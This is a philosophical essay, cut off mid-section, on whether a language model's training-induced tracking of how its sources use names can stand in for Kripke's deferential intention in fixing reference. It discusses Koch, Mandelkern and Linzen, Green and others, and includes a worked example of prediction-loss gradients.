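# Can a Language Model's Learned Tracking of Source Usage Replace the Intention to Defer?

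## How names keep their reference as they pass from speaker to speaker

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. The name "Cicero" stands for a Roman orator, and people still use it to say true and false things about him two thousand years after his death, though most of them know very little about him. Philosophers of language have long asked how this is possible. In recent years, some have asked the same question about large language models, computer systems that learn to produce text from a huge body of human writing. A model that learns from text alone has no contact with people or things except through what others have written.

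Suppose such a model outputs the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician, but Kurt Gödel proved this. The output may be a false statement about Peano, or it may only look like a statement and be about nobody, in which case it is not even false. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explore these two possibilities with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, you see ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to form the same sentence. You also get a text message with those words from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has said something false, whereas the ants have said nothing, even though you could read a message into their tracks.

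Luke's knowledge of Peano does not explain the difference between him and the ants, because in Mandelkern and Linzen's example he knows almost nothing about Peano. He had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of the single sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His one substantive belief about Peano is therefore false, and he could not tell Peano from Gödel. Yet his message is still about Peano, which is why it is mistaken. So a model's lack of such knowledge does not by itself show that the model, like the ants, fails to refer to Peano.

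### Descriptions, ignorance and error

The verdict on Luke conflicts with the description theory of names, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell and dominated the subject for much of the twentieth century. On this theory, a speaker associates a description with each name, and the name refers to the one thing that fits the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) illustrates the theory's appeal with a speaker who says "Boris likes to party" to a friend who knows two people of that name. Asked which Boris, the speaker replies "the former Prime Minister", and that seems to settle who was meant. The theory also explains why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was news to astronomers while "Venus is Venus" would not have been. All three names refer to one planet, but the first two are associated with different descriptions. John Searle later loosened the theory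 by replacing the single description with a cluster, so that a name refers to whatever satisfies enough of the descriptions in it.

Saul Kripke attacked both versions in lectures at Princeton in January 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Of his several arguments, the one that bears on language models concerns how little speakers know about the things they name and how much of what they believe is wrong. In the second lecture he broke the description theory into numbered theses. One is that the speaker believes some of the properties he associates with a name pick out a single individual. Another is that whatever uniquely satisfies most of those properties, suitably weighted, is the referent. A further thesis is that a name whose properties yield no unique object refers to nothing.

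Speakers' ignorance is a problem for the first of these. An ordinary person asked who Richard Feynman is may say "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people. That person still uses "Feynman" to refer to Feynman, even when asking who he is. Others can say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity but can describe that theory only as "Einstein's theory", so their description is circular.

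False beliefs about a name's bearer are a bigger problem for the description theory than ignorance. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt really proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Many people know nothing of Gödel except that he proved this theorem. In the imagined case their description fits Schmidt, so on the description theory they have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke replies, "We simply are not." Similarly, many people know Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, which Kripke had heard were Richard Dedekind's discovery. These people have a false belief about Peano, not a true belief about Dedekind. On the description theory, "Peano" in Luke's message would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true.

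A defender can look for a safer description, such as "the man to whom most people attribute the proof". Kripke replies that public opinion might shift without the speaker hearing of it, which would leave the speaker with an outdated belief about the same man as before. He adds that if everybody fixed the name this way, the community would be attributing the proof to whomever it attributes the proof to, and nobody would have settled who that is. The description "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano" also fails. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke, suppose that the contemporaries of Peano and Gödel had called both men "Georg Kreisel" and that later generations gave them the names we use, in which case Luke's message would still be about Peano.

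Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, grants that some descriptivists are still refining the kind of description that might determine what a name refers to. But he argues from Kripke's side of the dispute, as do Mandelkern and Linzen, because if reference required accurate identifying knowledge, a system that may have no knowledge in the ordinary sense would be ruled out from the start.

### Baptism and the chain of speakers

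Kripke's alternative begins with a baptism, as when parents name a baby in front of them. Kripke accepts that a description can sometimes fix the reference at this stage. If the astronomer Leverrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, for example, he named it as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of certain others. Kripke objects to the claim that descriptions also fix the reference for people who learn the name later. The parents talk about the child to friends, the friends talk to others, and the name spreads along a chain of speakers. Someone far down the chain can overhear "Feynman" in the marketplace, forget who said it, and still talk about Feynman from then on. Philosophers use the term "reference borrowing" for coming to refer with a word because others already refer with it, without independent access to the thing.

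Names can be passed on in print as well as in speech. In *The links of causal chains*, Kamp (2022) describes a student who reads in a textbook that Lavoisier gave the first proof that combustion involves the binding of oxygen. The student has never heard of Lavoisier before, and he opens a sort of mental file for him based on that sentence. His situation is very close to Luke's. Kamp notes a long-standing dispute over whether one such encounter gives a person proper command of a name. A model is better placed than Luke in this respect, because it meets well-known names in a great many passages. But it is worse placed in another, because Kamp takes the links of the chain to be representations in speakers' minds, and we can't simply assume that a model has anything like them.

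A speaker need not know the chain of people through which a name reached him. P. F. Strawson had already suggested that one person can borrow a reference from another, but he put the borrowing into a description, such as "the man Jones calls 'Gödel'". Kripke's counterexample is a speaker who learned "Cicero" from Smith and others, who used it for the orator. The speaker later comes to believe, mistakenly, that he got the name from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. On Strawson's account, he now refers to the spy. Kripke thinks he is plainly still talking about the orator, because the reference depends on where he actually got the name. This helps anyone who hopes to extend Kripke's account to language models, since they generally cannot say which documents they got a name from and, on his view, would not have to.

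Putnam argued for a similar view of common nouns. Most people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet someone who points at an elm and says "this is a beech" has said something false. His word "beech" still refers to beeches because of the word's history and his willingness to defer to people who know trees.

A causal chain is not enough to preserve reference, though. A chain may well run from children's use of "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but the children are probably not talking about the saint. Kripke therefore required that, each time a name is passed on, the person who receives it "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. The intention Kripke requires is a *deferential intention*. The usage it defers to is *source usage*,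 which is the usage in the speech or text from which a person acquires the word.

Kripke stated all this somewhat cautiously. He qualified the condition with "I think", and he said more than once that he was offering a better picture than the description theorists', not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The debate over language models depends partly on how strictly we should read the word "intend" in such a tentative passage. Luke presumably meets the condition without thinking about it, and ants do not meet it, but it is harder to decide whether the model does.

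### What the word stands for and what the speaker means

Intentions bear on reference in a second way, distinct from the one just described. Two men see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. "What is Jones doing?" asks one. "Raking the leaves," says the other. Kripke says that the two are in some sense talking about Smith, but are using "Jones" as a name of Jones. Jones is the *semantic referent*, the thing the word stands for, and Smith is the *speaker's referent*. Kripke defined the speaker's referent in a 1977 paper, which the University of Notre Dame's *Kripke on Donnellan* explains for students, as the object the speaker wishes to talk about on a given occasion and believes to be the semantic referent.

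The question here is whether a language model's words have semantic reference. Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, asks only whether the word "Peano" in a model's output stands for Peano, and leaves aside whether the model itself means to pick anybody out. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, insist on the same distinction and complain that Mandelkern and Linzen sometimes fail to keep to it. They point out that a photocopied page of a biography of Shakespeare contains words that refer to the poet, although the photocopier refers to nobody. So one can consistently hold that a model's word refers even if the model does not.

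Intentions may still matter, because, as Koch observes, Kripke's condition on passing a name along is itself a condition on semantic reference. It requires a very general intention to use the name as others use it, whoever its bearer may be. A different intention, specific to the occasion, fixes the speaker's referent. The two men watching the leaf-raker have both intentions. The general one makes Jones the semantic referent, and the specific one makes Smith the speaker's referent. A model might lack the specific kind and still need the general kind, or something that serves the same function.

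### How a language model comes by its words

A language model operates on tokens, which are units of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A program splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and may well split "Peano" into two. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the function again.

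*Pre-training* gives the weights their values. Developers run the model over a large corpus, and at each position they compare its prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, is

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. If the corpus has "Peano axioms" and the model, having processed "Peano", gave "axioms" a probability of 0.5, the loss (in natural logarithms) is about 0.7. Had it given 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. An optimisation procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss. Repeated over an enormous number of tokens, this makes the model's use of a word vary with the use of that word in the corpus, and pushes it back toward the corpus where it strays. The result is what the rest of the discussion is about: a *tracking disposition*,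 a learned tendency for one's use of a word to vary with source usage and to be corrected toward it.

The formula has terms only for text, not for Peano or truth, so a corpus full of Luke's sentence would train a model to repeat Luke's mistake. This may show that the model has no connection to Peano, or that it is in the same position as Luke.

*Post-training* is everything developers do after pre-training to shape how the model answers and acts. In Koch's example, a model fresh from pre-training might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because the text could be a list of quiz questions. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with suitable answers, and then on people's judgements of its responses. Many now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. These later stages reward something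 other than agreement with the corpus, so they may change some of the habits of word use that the model learned in pre-training.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in service. If a user introduces a new name in a chat, the model can keep using it because the user's words remain in its input. Koch notes that any reference acquired this way is confined to that chat. The weights are therefore corrected toward source usage during training. In use, the model still responds to how its input uses a word, but its errors no longer change its weights.

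The model begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, the token's input vector, which it looks up in a table. The vector for "Washington" is the same whether the passage concerns the president, the city or the state. The model's successive layers then recompute the list at each position, using information from earlier tokens. They produce a *contextual representation*, an internal state for the word as it occurs in this passage. If anything inside the model distinguishes Washington the man from Washington the city, it must be in this representation, because the input vector is the same for both. A name split into several tokens has no single input vector, and the model can first treat those tokens as one name in the contextual representation of the last token.

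### The question and four answers

Kripke required an intention to defer at the point where a name passes from one user to the next. At roughly that point, training gives a model a disposition to track how its sources use the name. Whether or not this disposition counts as an intention, it might be a *functional substitute* for one if it can secure semantic reference in the same way. The answer matters because someone who believes the model's sentence about Peano has been misinformed by a false statement only if the sentence made a statement at all.

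Koch argues that a model's learned tracking of source usage can replace the intention to defer, because training secures the continuity with earlier usage that Kripke wanted the intention to secure. A second answer, which Mandelkern and Linzen describe and leave open, is that this tracking already is an intention, of the undemanding, implicit kind we credit to young children. A third is that this kind of reference never required the intention. On this view, it is enough that the model's words derive from human words by something like copying, as Lederman and Mahowald argue for much of what models produce, or that they have inherited the function those words have in human language. The fourth answer is that the tracking cannot replace an intention, because what a model trained on text tracks is patterns among words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) hold, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models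 are Meaningless*, that literal meaning requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have.

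## What Kripke's intention does and what a substitute would have to do

A man who names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" is starting a new use of an old word, not making a mistake about the emperor. Kripke adds in a footnote that this man can teach the aardvark's name to other people, and that each of them will then have a historical connection to the Emperor of the French, "but not one of the required type". The connection is real, since the aardvark would probably have had a different name if the emperor had. So getting a word from earlier speakers does not distinguish the aardvark's owner from a schoolchild who learns "Napoleon" in a history lesson. Unlike the owner, the child means to go on using the name as the teacher does.

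Kripke says that his outline "takes the notion of intending to use the same reference as a given". Sameness of reference is therefore part of what the speaker intends, and Kripke does not have to explain how the intention preserves it. A training process does not specify sameness of reference, so anyone who replaces the intention with training has to explain why training preserves a word's reference, and not just its spelling or the words it usually appears with.

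### When the speaker needs the intention, and what it is about

Koch points out that Kripke's sentence about passing names along leaves several questions open. Does the speaker need a deferential intention, or is it enough that he has no *conflicting intention*, such as the aardvark owner's intention to use the name for something else? Does he need the deferential intention only when he learns the name, or every time he uses it? And is that intention about a particular person, or about whoever the source meant?

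An intention about a particular person, which philosophers call *de re*, seems to require knowing who that person is. Luke does not know who Peano is, and on Kripke's account he does not need to. Koch therefore rejects the de re version of the intention to defer. Luke can easily have the alternative, a *de dicto* intention to use "Peano" for whoever others use it for.

Koch argues that later uses of a name do not require even this modest intention, because people use names more or less automatically. If I mention Obama to you, I probably intend to tell you something about him, but I do not also intend, each time I say the name, to use it as the people I learned it from did. So a later use keeps its reference as long as the speaker has not formed a conflicting intention.

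Learning a name takes more than starting to make the same sounds as other speakers. The newcomer must "do something to ensure continuity" between how others have used the name and how he will use it. Koch thinks the de dicto intention is a plausible way for human beings to do this, but he states the requirement broadly enough that it could be met in other ways. He needs that breadth because he assumes that language models have no intentions and holds that their design secures the continuity instead.

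Kripke's wording gives Koch some support on timing, because Kripke says the speaker must have the intention "when he learns it". Michael Devitt, another defender of causal theories of reference, reads these words literally. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, doubts that Kripke meant to require the intention at every use. Kripke is less definite elsewhere. In the addenda to his lectures, for example, he mentions a speaker's "intention to agree in reference with those from whom he picked up the name" without saying when the speaker has it.

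Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, instead reads Kripke as requiring speakers to have the intention "at each point", so my use of "Nixon" today refers to Nixon partly because I intend today's use to have the same reference as my source's. If Koch is right, a language model's substitute for the intention has to operate during training, when the model acquires the name, but if Ostertag is right, it has to operate in every output, after the weights have stopped changing.

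### Can a speaker change his mind later?

Kipper and Soysal, in *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, think it is a mistake to confine the requirement to the moment of learning. They take Devitt as their target and borrow an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which a patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so the patient is wrong, and according to Burge he is wrong about arthritis because his word has the meaning experts give it. Now suppose that the patient used to defer to the experts but decides one day to use "arthritis" for a broader condition that includes inflamed muscles. Surely he can do that. But if only his original intention counts, Kipper and Soysal argue, his word must keep the experts' meaning. They find this no less absurd than the idea that we have no control over what our words mean.

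Koch replies that the objection misses Devitt's point and his own. They claim only that a speaker does not have to keep renewing his original intention if he forms no conflicting one. The patient's decision is a conflicting intention, and they allow that this is enough to change what his word refers to. This seems right, because a speaker can drop an intention without adopting a contrary one, and the patient in the example does both. Kipper and Soysal themselves describe a position much like Koch's as more promising for their opponents, and they give a separate argument against it.

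It matters whether that position holds up, because Kipper and Soysal want to revive the description theory of names. They start from two principles that they think Kripke accepts. First, if a speaker intends a name to refer to whatever has a certain property, the name refers to that thing because of the intention. Second, if some outside relation fixes the reference of a name, the speaker must intend that relation to fix it. Suppose Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because Peano stands at the start of the chain that led to Luke. By the second principle, Luke must intend to refer to whoever stands at the start of that chain. By the first, this intention already explains the reference, so Luke refers to Peano by way of a description.

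Kripke had considered a description of roughly this kind. He objected that it would occur only to speakers who had mastered a complex theory of reference, and that it already used the notion of the speaker's own reference. Kipper and Soysal answer the first objection by saying that a speaker can associate a property with a name without being aware of it. If external history can fix the reference of a speaker who merely lacks a conflicting intention, the argument for descriptions fails. So a follower of Kripke has a reason, independent of language models, to require less of speakers at later uses of a name.

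### Madagascar

Reference can shift even when every speaker in a chain has the deferential intention. The standard example comes from Evans's *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), which takes it from a Victorian book on place names. According to that book, "Madagascar" was a name for part of the African mainland, and it became the name of the island because Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors. The real history is more complicated, so Michaelson uses a simplified version.

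Up to the thirteenth century, people use "Madagascar" only for a part of the mainland. Marco Polo hears the name from sailors and intends to use it for whatever they use it for, an intention he never gives up. He also somehow comes to believe, mistakenly, that the place is an island. His *Travels* spreads both the name and the mistake, and his readers take up the name with the same intention to defer. For generations, European mapmakers draw a large island off the east coast of Africa and label it "Madagascar". Around 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias is blown off course and comes upon a real island. He believes he is at that spot on the map and calls the island "Madagascar".

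Today "Madagascar" refers to the island, although nobody decided to rename anything. Kripke's rough statement of his view implies that the name should still refer to a stretch of the mainland. Evans concluded that the causal theory needed changing. Kripke replied in his addenda that a present intention to refer to the island overrides the older intention to preserve the reference, because people use names mainly to communicate with one another. He left a precise account for later. Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), uses the distinction between de re and de dicto attitudes to explain why this case differs from the Gödel and Schmidt case. The distinction presumably applies because Dias was looking at the island he was talking about, whereas people who credit Gödel with Schmidt's theorem have had no such contact with Schmidt.

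Causal theorists disagree about when the name came to refer to the island. On Devitt's account, as Michaelson presents it, the thoughts behind each use of a name either support its existing reference or work against it, and the reference changes once enough speakers' thoughts work against it. Dias and his crew would therefore have said false things about the mainland for some time while they were on the island. Michaelson prefers to say that Dias baptised the island without intending to, and that his remark counts as a baptism rather than a mere slip because other people later began to use the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions regarding the island. On either account, the intention to defer was present but did not prevent the shift.

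The intention to defer did not keep "Madagascar" referring to part of the mainland, so a substitute for it does not have to be infallible either. Koch claims more than he needs when he writes that a model's pre-training "guarantees" continuity with earlier usage. But the Madagascar case would not excuse a learned disposition that failed to preserve reference under ordinary conditions. The name's reference changed only after Marco Polo's false belief and generations of maps, and there had to be a real island to which the name could attach.

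### Four jobs

In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark starts a new use of the name instead of continuing the old one. Kripke clearly meant the intention to prevent this, since that is the whole point of the example. For a language model, then, having "Napoleon" in the training corpus is not enough. Something has to make the model's use of the name a continuation of the use in the corpus, and not just an effect of it.

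A speaker who continues an old use must also be continuing a particular one. A girl who hears "Napoleon" from her history teacher and then from the owner of the aardvark called Napoleon can continue either use, and something has to determine which one she is continuing when she next says the name. Kripke's condition mentions a source, "the man from whom he heard it", but he mostly lets the actual history of how the speaker got the name determine which use it is. For example, a speaker who misremembers where he got "Cicero" still refers to the orator.

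The hearer's deference also cannot always make up for what the source leaves out. Kripke describes a teacher who tells his class that George Smith was the first to square the circle. The teacher picked the first name that came into his head, which happens to be his neighbour's. The pupils presumably mean to use the name as he does, and a causal chain leads back to the neighbour. Yet Kripke doubts that they now have a false belief about the neighbour, and asks why their belief should be about him rather than any other man called George Smith.

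Koch explicitly treats selecting which practice a speaker continues as part of the intention's role. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, a reply to the philosopher Mitchell Green, he writes that Kripke's requirement also rules out a speaker who continues "some other practice instead". This selection is bound to be hard for a model, which learns from text about a great many people named George Smith.

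A third job is to exclude deviation after the speaker has learned the name. Kripke's condition, read literally, does not do this. He allows that a speaker may decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and remarks, "There's nothing really preventing it." The requirement that later uses be free of conflicting intentions comes from Devitt and Koch, though it fits what Kripke says. This requirement excludes only deliberate departures. Polo satisfied it, and the reference of "Madagascar" still drifted without anyone choosing to change it.

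The job furthest from Kripke's text is making the speaker answerable to the source, so that he has reason to correct himself when his use departs from the source's. Kripke does describe a speaker correcting himself. Someone who wrongly thinks that Aristotle wrote a certain passage may use "Aristotle", in a loose sense, for its real author. Kripke says that when this speaker learns the truth, he will withdraw both what he said and his use of the name. Kripke offers this as a sign that the name was never ambiguous, but he does not say that the deferential intention produces the correction or that borrowing a name requires it.

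Later writers gave correction a larger role. In Burge's original story, the patient gives up the belief that he has arthritis in his thigh once the doctor corrects him, and Kipper and Soysal take this to reveal what he intended "arthritis" to refer to. They also imagine a speaker, Ella, who learns that the person at the origin of her use of "Gödel" won the Einstein award in 1951. She remains 90 per cent sure that Gödel did not win it and, if asked, says that facts about that person have no bearing on whether Gödel did. Kipper and Soysal conclude that the causal chain does not determine whom Ella's "Gödel" refers to.

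Their verdict is persuasive if Ella understands the question and still dismisses it. It is less persuasive if a speaker has never thought about causal chains, because she might fail to connect the two pieces of information for that reason alone. For a model, showing that training moves its use of a word back toward the corpus would not by itself show that the earlier use was a mistake.

### Doing the work and being an intention

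The claim that a model's tracking disposition can stand in for Kripke's intention could mean that the disposition plays the same role in determining reference as a deferential intention would, or that it is a deferential intention. The second claim implies the first, but the first could be true even if the second is false. A spell-checker, for example, can make a text match the dictionary as well as a writer who intends to follow it, but the spell-checker has no intentions.

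Koch defends only the claim that something else could do the intention's work, and he believes Kripke could accept it. He says that Kripke is "quite explicit" about requiring the intention in order to secure continuity, which is a little strong. Kripke states the condition, gives the aardvark example, and then suggests in parentheses that "some such failure to keep the reference fixed" may explain what happened to "Santa Claus". This does suggest that the intention's purpose is to keep the reference fixed, which supports Koch's reading. Ostertag, however, calls the intention an "ineliminable part" of what makes a name refer. If he is right, nothing that merely does the same work will satisfy Kripke. One would have to show that models really have such intentions, or else disagree with Kripke and deny that reference depends on deference.

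Kipper and Soysal's second argument, which Koch's reply to them does not address, would bring the two claims much closer together. They define an intention to refer to the things with a certain property as a disposition to adjust one's credences, or degrees of belief, to information about those things. In their example, an aardvark owner called Fritz learns that the animal he is walking is not the one he originally named "Napoleon". If he stops believing that he is walking Napoleon, he still intends to comply with the original naming. If he goes on believing it, he is treating the original naming as irrelevant, and the name has plausibly changed its reference. He must do one or the other, so every speaker either defers or deviates. If that is correct, the speaker Koch describes as merely lacking a conflicting intention does have an intention to defer, in the form of a disposition.

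The argument depends on the definition. Kipper and Soysal let practically any pattern count as a property, so they suggest that a speaker whose dispositions do not follow one property will follow another. This makes intentions very easy to have, and someone who thinks that intending to defer involves more than a regular pattern of response has no reason to accept the definition. The definition also applies to rational speakers with credences. To extend it to a language model, one would have to show that the model has degrees of belief which it adjusts to information about Peano. Showing that its outputs change when the text it learns from changes would not be enough.

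The two claims need different evidence. To test whether the disposition can do what Kripke's intention does, one can change how the sources use a name and see whether the model's use changes with them, whether it follows the right source when there are several, and whether it stays with that source later on. These tests don't require a theory of intention, but finding out whether the disposition is an intention does. A functionalist would look for the right *functional role*, the typical causes and effects that define a kind of mental state, and would want to know whether the model has anything like the beliefs and aims with which a person's intentions interact. Close agreement with source usage is weak evidence that the model has an intention, since a spell-checker agrees closely with the dictionary without intending to defer to it. Proof that models have no intentions would not affect Koch's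 claim, and would count against reference in models only for those who, like Ostertag's Kripke, think that nothing can replace the intention.

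## The view that training does the work of the intention

Koch begins by granting the sceptics that language models have no mental states, at least not in the sense in which people have them, and therefore no intentions. He thinks this is widely agreed, but he also has a tactical reason for assuming it. If a model's words can refer even though it has no mental states, then anyone who thinks models do have them should find it even easier to accept that their words refer. The philosopher Fintan Mallory had drawn the opposite conclusion. He argued that some causal chain may connect a chatbot's output with its corpus, but that the machine does not secure that chain by intentionally repeating anything.

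### Koch's argument

Koch first asks which parts of Kripke's account a model could satisfy. A model trained on text cannot baptise anyone by pointing, though Koch allows that it might introduce a new name with a description. He is more interested in familiar names. People wrote the corpus, and their uses of "Barack Obama" are links in chains that lead back to Obama. Koch asks whether training adds the model to those chains. As with a human learner, something has to secure continuity between the earlier uses and the model's own.

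Koch says that in a model, the "design architecture" takes the place of the intention to defer. Developers build models to use words "in just the same way" as the corpus's authors did, so the model's use of "Obama" continues the corpus's use. The model borrows the name's reference during training, mainly during pre-training. On Koch's account of later uses, the name then keeps its reference unless its user forms a conflicting intention. A model without intentions cannot form one, so although the lack of intentions looks like a problem while the model is learning a name, it later helps preserve the name's reference.

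Koch believes that Kripke could accept all this, because Kripke required the intention only to exclude speakers who knowingly depart from the usage they have picked up. Koch thinks a system with no intentions can instead be built so that such cases "cannot occur". In his reply to Green, he says that people's intentions matter because people are free to choose whether to continue a practice of using a name, whereas a model has no such choice.

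Koch seems to use "design architecture" to mean a model's training, so it is not quite the right term. A model's architecture usually means the arrangement of its computations, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that developers can train much the same arrangement on brain scans or protein data. Training on human text, with a loss that penalises departures from it, ties a language model to human usage. This reading of Koch fits a footnote in which he says that pre-training guarantees the continuity and admits that someone could train a system to deviate from human usage.

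Koch thinks the argument also works on Evans's rival to Kripke's theory, according to which a name refers to the dominant source of the information that people associate with it. He suggests that the model's counterpart of this information is its stored data about which words tend to surround the name. The name would then refer to the dominant source of the information that the people who wrote the corpus associated with it. Koch also extends his conclusion to words for kinds of thing, such as "gold" and "tiger", because they pass from speaker to speaker much as names do.

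### What the prediction loss corrects

Koch says little about how training secures continuity, but the prediction loss gives his claim some content. Before a model assigns probabilities, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. If z_k is the logit of token k, the model turns the logits into probabilities by the formula

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

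The loss for one token of text, −ln p(target), is therefore the same as −z_target + ln Σ_j exp(z_j). The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each logit rises. Differentiating gives

- p − 1 for the target, the token that the text actually contains, and
- p for every other token.

*Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (2026) gives the full derivation. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of the token in the text and lowers the logits of all the others. The more probability the model had given one of those other tokens, the more training lowers its logit.

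Peano was born near Cuneo, a town in north-west Italy. Suppose the model has processed the words "Peano was born near" and the next word in the text is "Cuneo". The model gives "Cuneo" a probability of 0.10 and "Turin" 0.60. For simplicity, the table treats each town's name as a single token and groups the rest of the vocabulary into one more. It shows the effect of subtracting from each logit its gradient.

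| Next token | Probability before | Gradient | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuneo | 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.90 | 0.31 |
| Turin | 0.60 | +0.60 | −0.60 | 0.41 |
| everything else | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.28 |

The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.18, and a second step of the same kind would raise the probability of "Cuneo" to about 0.56. In real training, the optimiser changes the logits only indirectly, by adjusting the weights that produce them. Its steps are also far smaller, so a single sentence has much less effect. Because the model uses the same weights everywhere, a change made for this sentence also alters its predictions in other passages.

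Training corrects the model toward the source in a fairly plain sense. The difference between the model's prediction and the text determines the direction and size of the change, and the change makes the difference smaller. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the general rule that the gradient on a token's logit is p_k − Q_k, where p_k is the probability the model assigns to that token and Q_k is the probability the training signal assigns to it. When texts disagree, the model's probabilities move toward the proportions in the texts. If seven in ten of the relevant passages continued with "Cuneo" and three in ten with "Turin", the average gradient would reach zero once the model's probabilities were 0.70 and 0.30.

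If the text had said "Turin", the same step would have raised "Turin" from 0.60 to 0.74 and cut "Cuneo" to less than 0.08, so training fits the model to a false sentence in the source just as well as to a true one. This doesn't count against Koch, because Luke's deference did not protect him from a false source either. A substitute for the intention to defer should follow the source's use of the name, even in false sentences.

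The example raises a more serious question for Koch, because the step corrected the word that comes after "Peano". Predicting "Turin" is at worst a mistake about Peano's birthplace, not a use of "Peano" for a different man, and the loss does not distinguish between the two. Koch needs training to give the model a settled use of the name itself, and Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how it might. Their example is "racket", which is one word for a piece of sports equipment and another for a noise. Early in training, the contextual representations of its various occurrences differ only by small random amounts. The loss then pushes some of them in a direction that makes "tennis" and "serve" more probable nearby, and others in a direction that favours "din" and "banging". Eventually the representations take on stable values, which the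 model keeps using after training.

If the same happens with names, training not only adjusts the odds on the next word but also gives the model an internal state for "Peano" that earlier uses of the name have shaped and that affects its later outputs. Stone and Stojnić compare this with the way a person adds a word to a mental dictionary after hearing others use it. Such a state suits Koch's purpose well because it would provide the continuity between earlier uses of the name and the model's own.

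### "Just the same way"

Mitchell Green agrees with Koch that models' words refer, but finds Koch's argument needlessly controversial. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* focuses on the claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learn from. He notes that this claim is about how developers design models, not quite about what the models do, and raises two objections to it.

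One objection is that people do not appear to learn words the way models do. Models represent pieces of text as points in a continuous space, positioned according to their statistical distribution in the corpus. Some theories in psychology may hold that people learn words this way too, but Koch would have to show that such a theory is correct and its rivals are wrong.

The other objection, about performance, is that what models do with words can differ drastically from what the people who wrote the training texts did with them. A text might record someone looking at a beach ball and calling it red, apologising, or warning a friend. A model without perception cannot describe a ball in view, or at least cannot understand the description as a sighted person can. Koch also declines to credit models with the sophistication that apologies and warnings require.

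Koch answers the first objection by saying that he never claimed models were psychologically similar to people. Developers build models to reproduce human usage as closely as possible, and a model can do that by quite different means. He accepts that the differences raised in the second objection are real but says they do not affect reference. The causal theory was designed to allow for speakers who could not recognise the bearer of a name if they saw him, and a person who could not apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name.

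Both replies have some merit, but the first relies on what developers designed models to do, and Green had already remarked that this is not the same as what models do. A badly built copying machine does not preserve a text just because its makers wanted it to. Koch would do better to rely on the training process, which corrects the model regardless of what anyone intended. Otherwise his view becomes the one Wheeler defends in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, that the designers' intentions give a model's words their meaning.

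Green asks whether "largely the same way" might be enough for Koch's argument. He answers "perhaps" and moves on to his own proposal, that a model's words have their ordinary meaning because the model produces them in a manner sensitive to grammar. In this weaker wording, Koch's phrase can mean two things. It may mean that the model applies "Peano" to the same man as the corpus does, but Koch cannot assume that, since it is what he wants to prove. Or it may mean that the model puts "Peano" in the same sorts of sentences as the corpus does. The prediction loss supports this second claim, but Koch then has to show that using a name in similar sentences gives it the same reference.

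Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a community wrote exactly the same strings as English speakers but meant very different things by them, training on its texts would plausibly produce exactly the same weights. Koch can answer that the names in that community would have a different history, and that on Kripke's account a name's history determines who bears it. The weights need only make the model's use of the name continue whatever history the corpus has, without containing information about that history. Using the name in "largely the same way" is then good enough, since a person can also continue a practice while getting a good deal wrong. This answer leaves open whether the dependence that training produces amounts to continuing a practice or only to being affected by one.

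Green also disagrees with Koch about later uses, although Koch's reply says that he does not seem to. For these uses, Koch requires only that the speaker have no conflicting intention. Green thinks that a speaker needs an intention at each use, though it may be implicit, like the intentions that guide us when we walk or eat. A speaker might mention Obama several times and then, when asked whom she meant, say that she had no intention of referring to anyone. She would meet Koch's requirement, but Green says that her answer would undermine our confidence that she was referring to the former president.

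On Koch's view, a model is always in this woman's position. But Green's example mainly casts doubt on whether *she* was referring to Obama, which is a matter of speaker's reference. If she was reading a headline aloud to test a microphone, she may not have meant to talk about anybody, yet the name in the headline still referred to Obama when she read it. So Koch can probably keep his weaker requirement, as long as he claims only semantic reference for models.

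### Napoleon the aardvark again

The claim that deviant uses cannot occur is harder to defend. Suppose a user tells a model that she has a pet aardvark called Napoleon and asks how often to bathe him. If the model uses the name "Napoleon" in its answer, the name refers to the aardvark, although it hardly ever refers to an aardvark in the training corpus.

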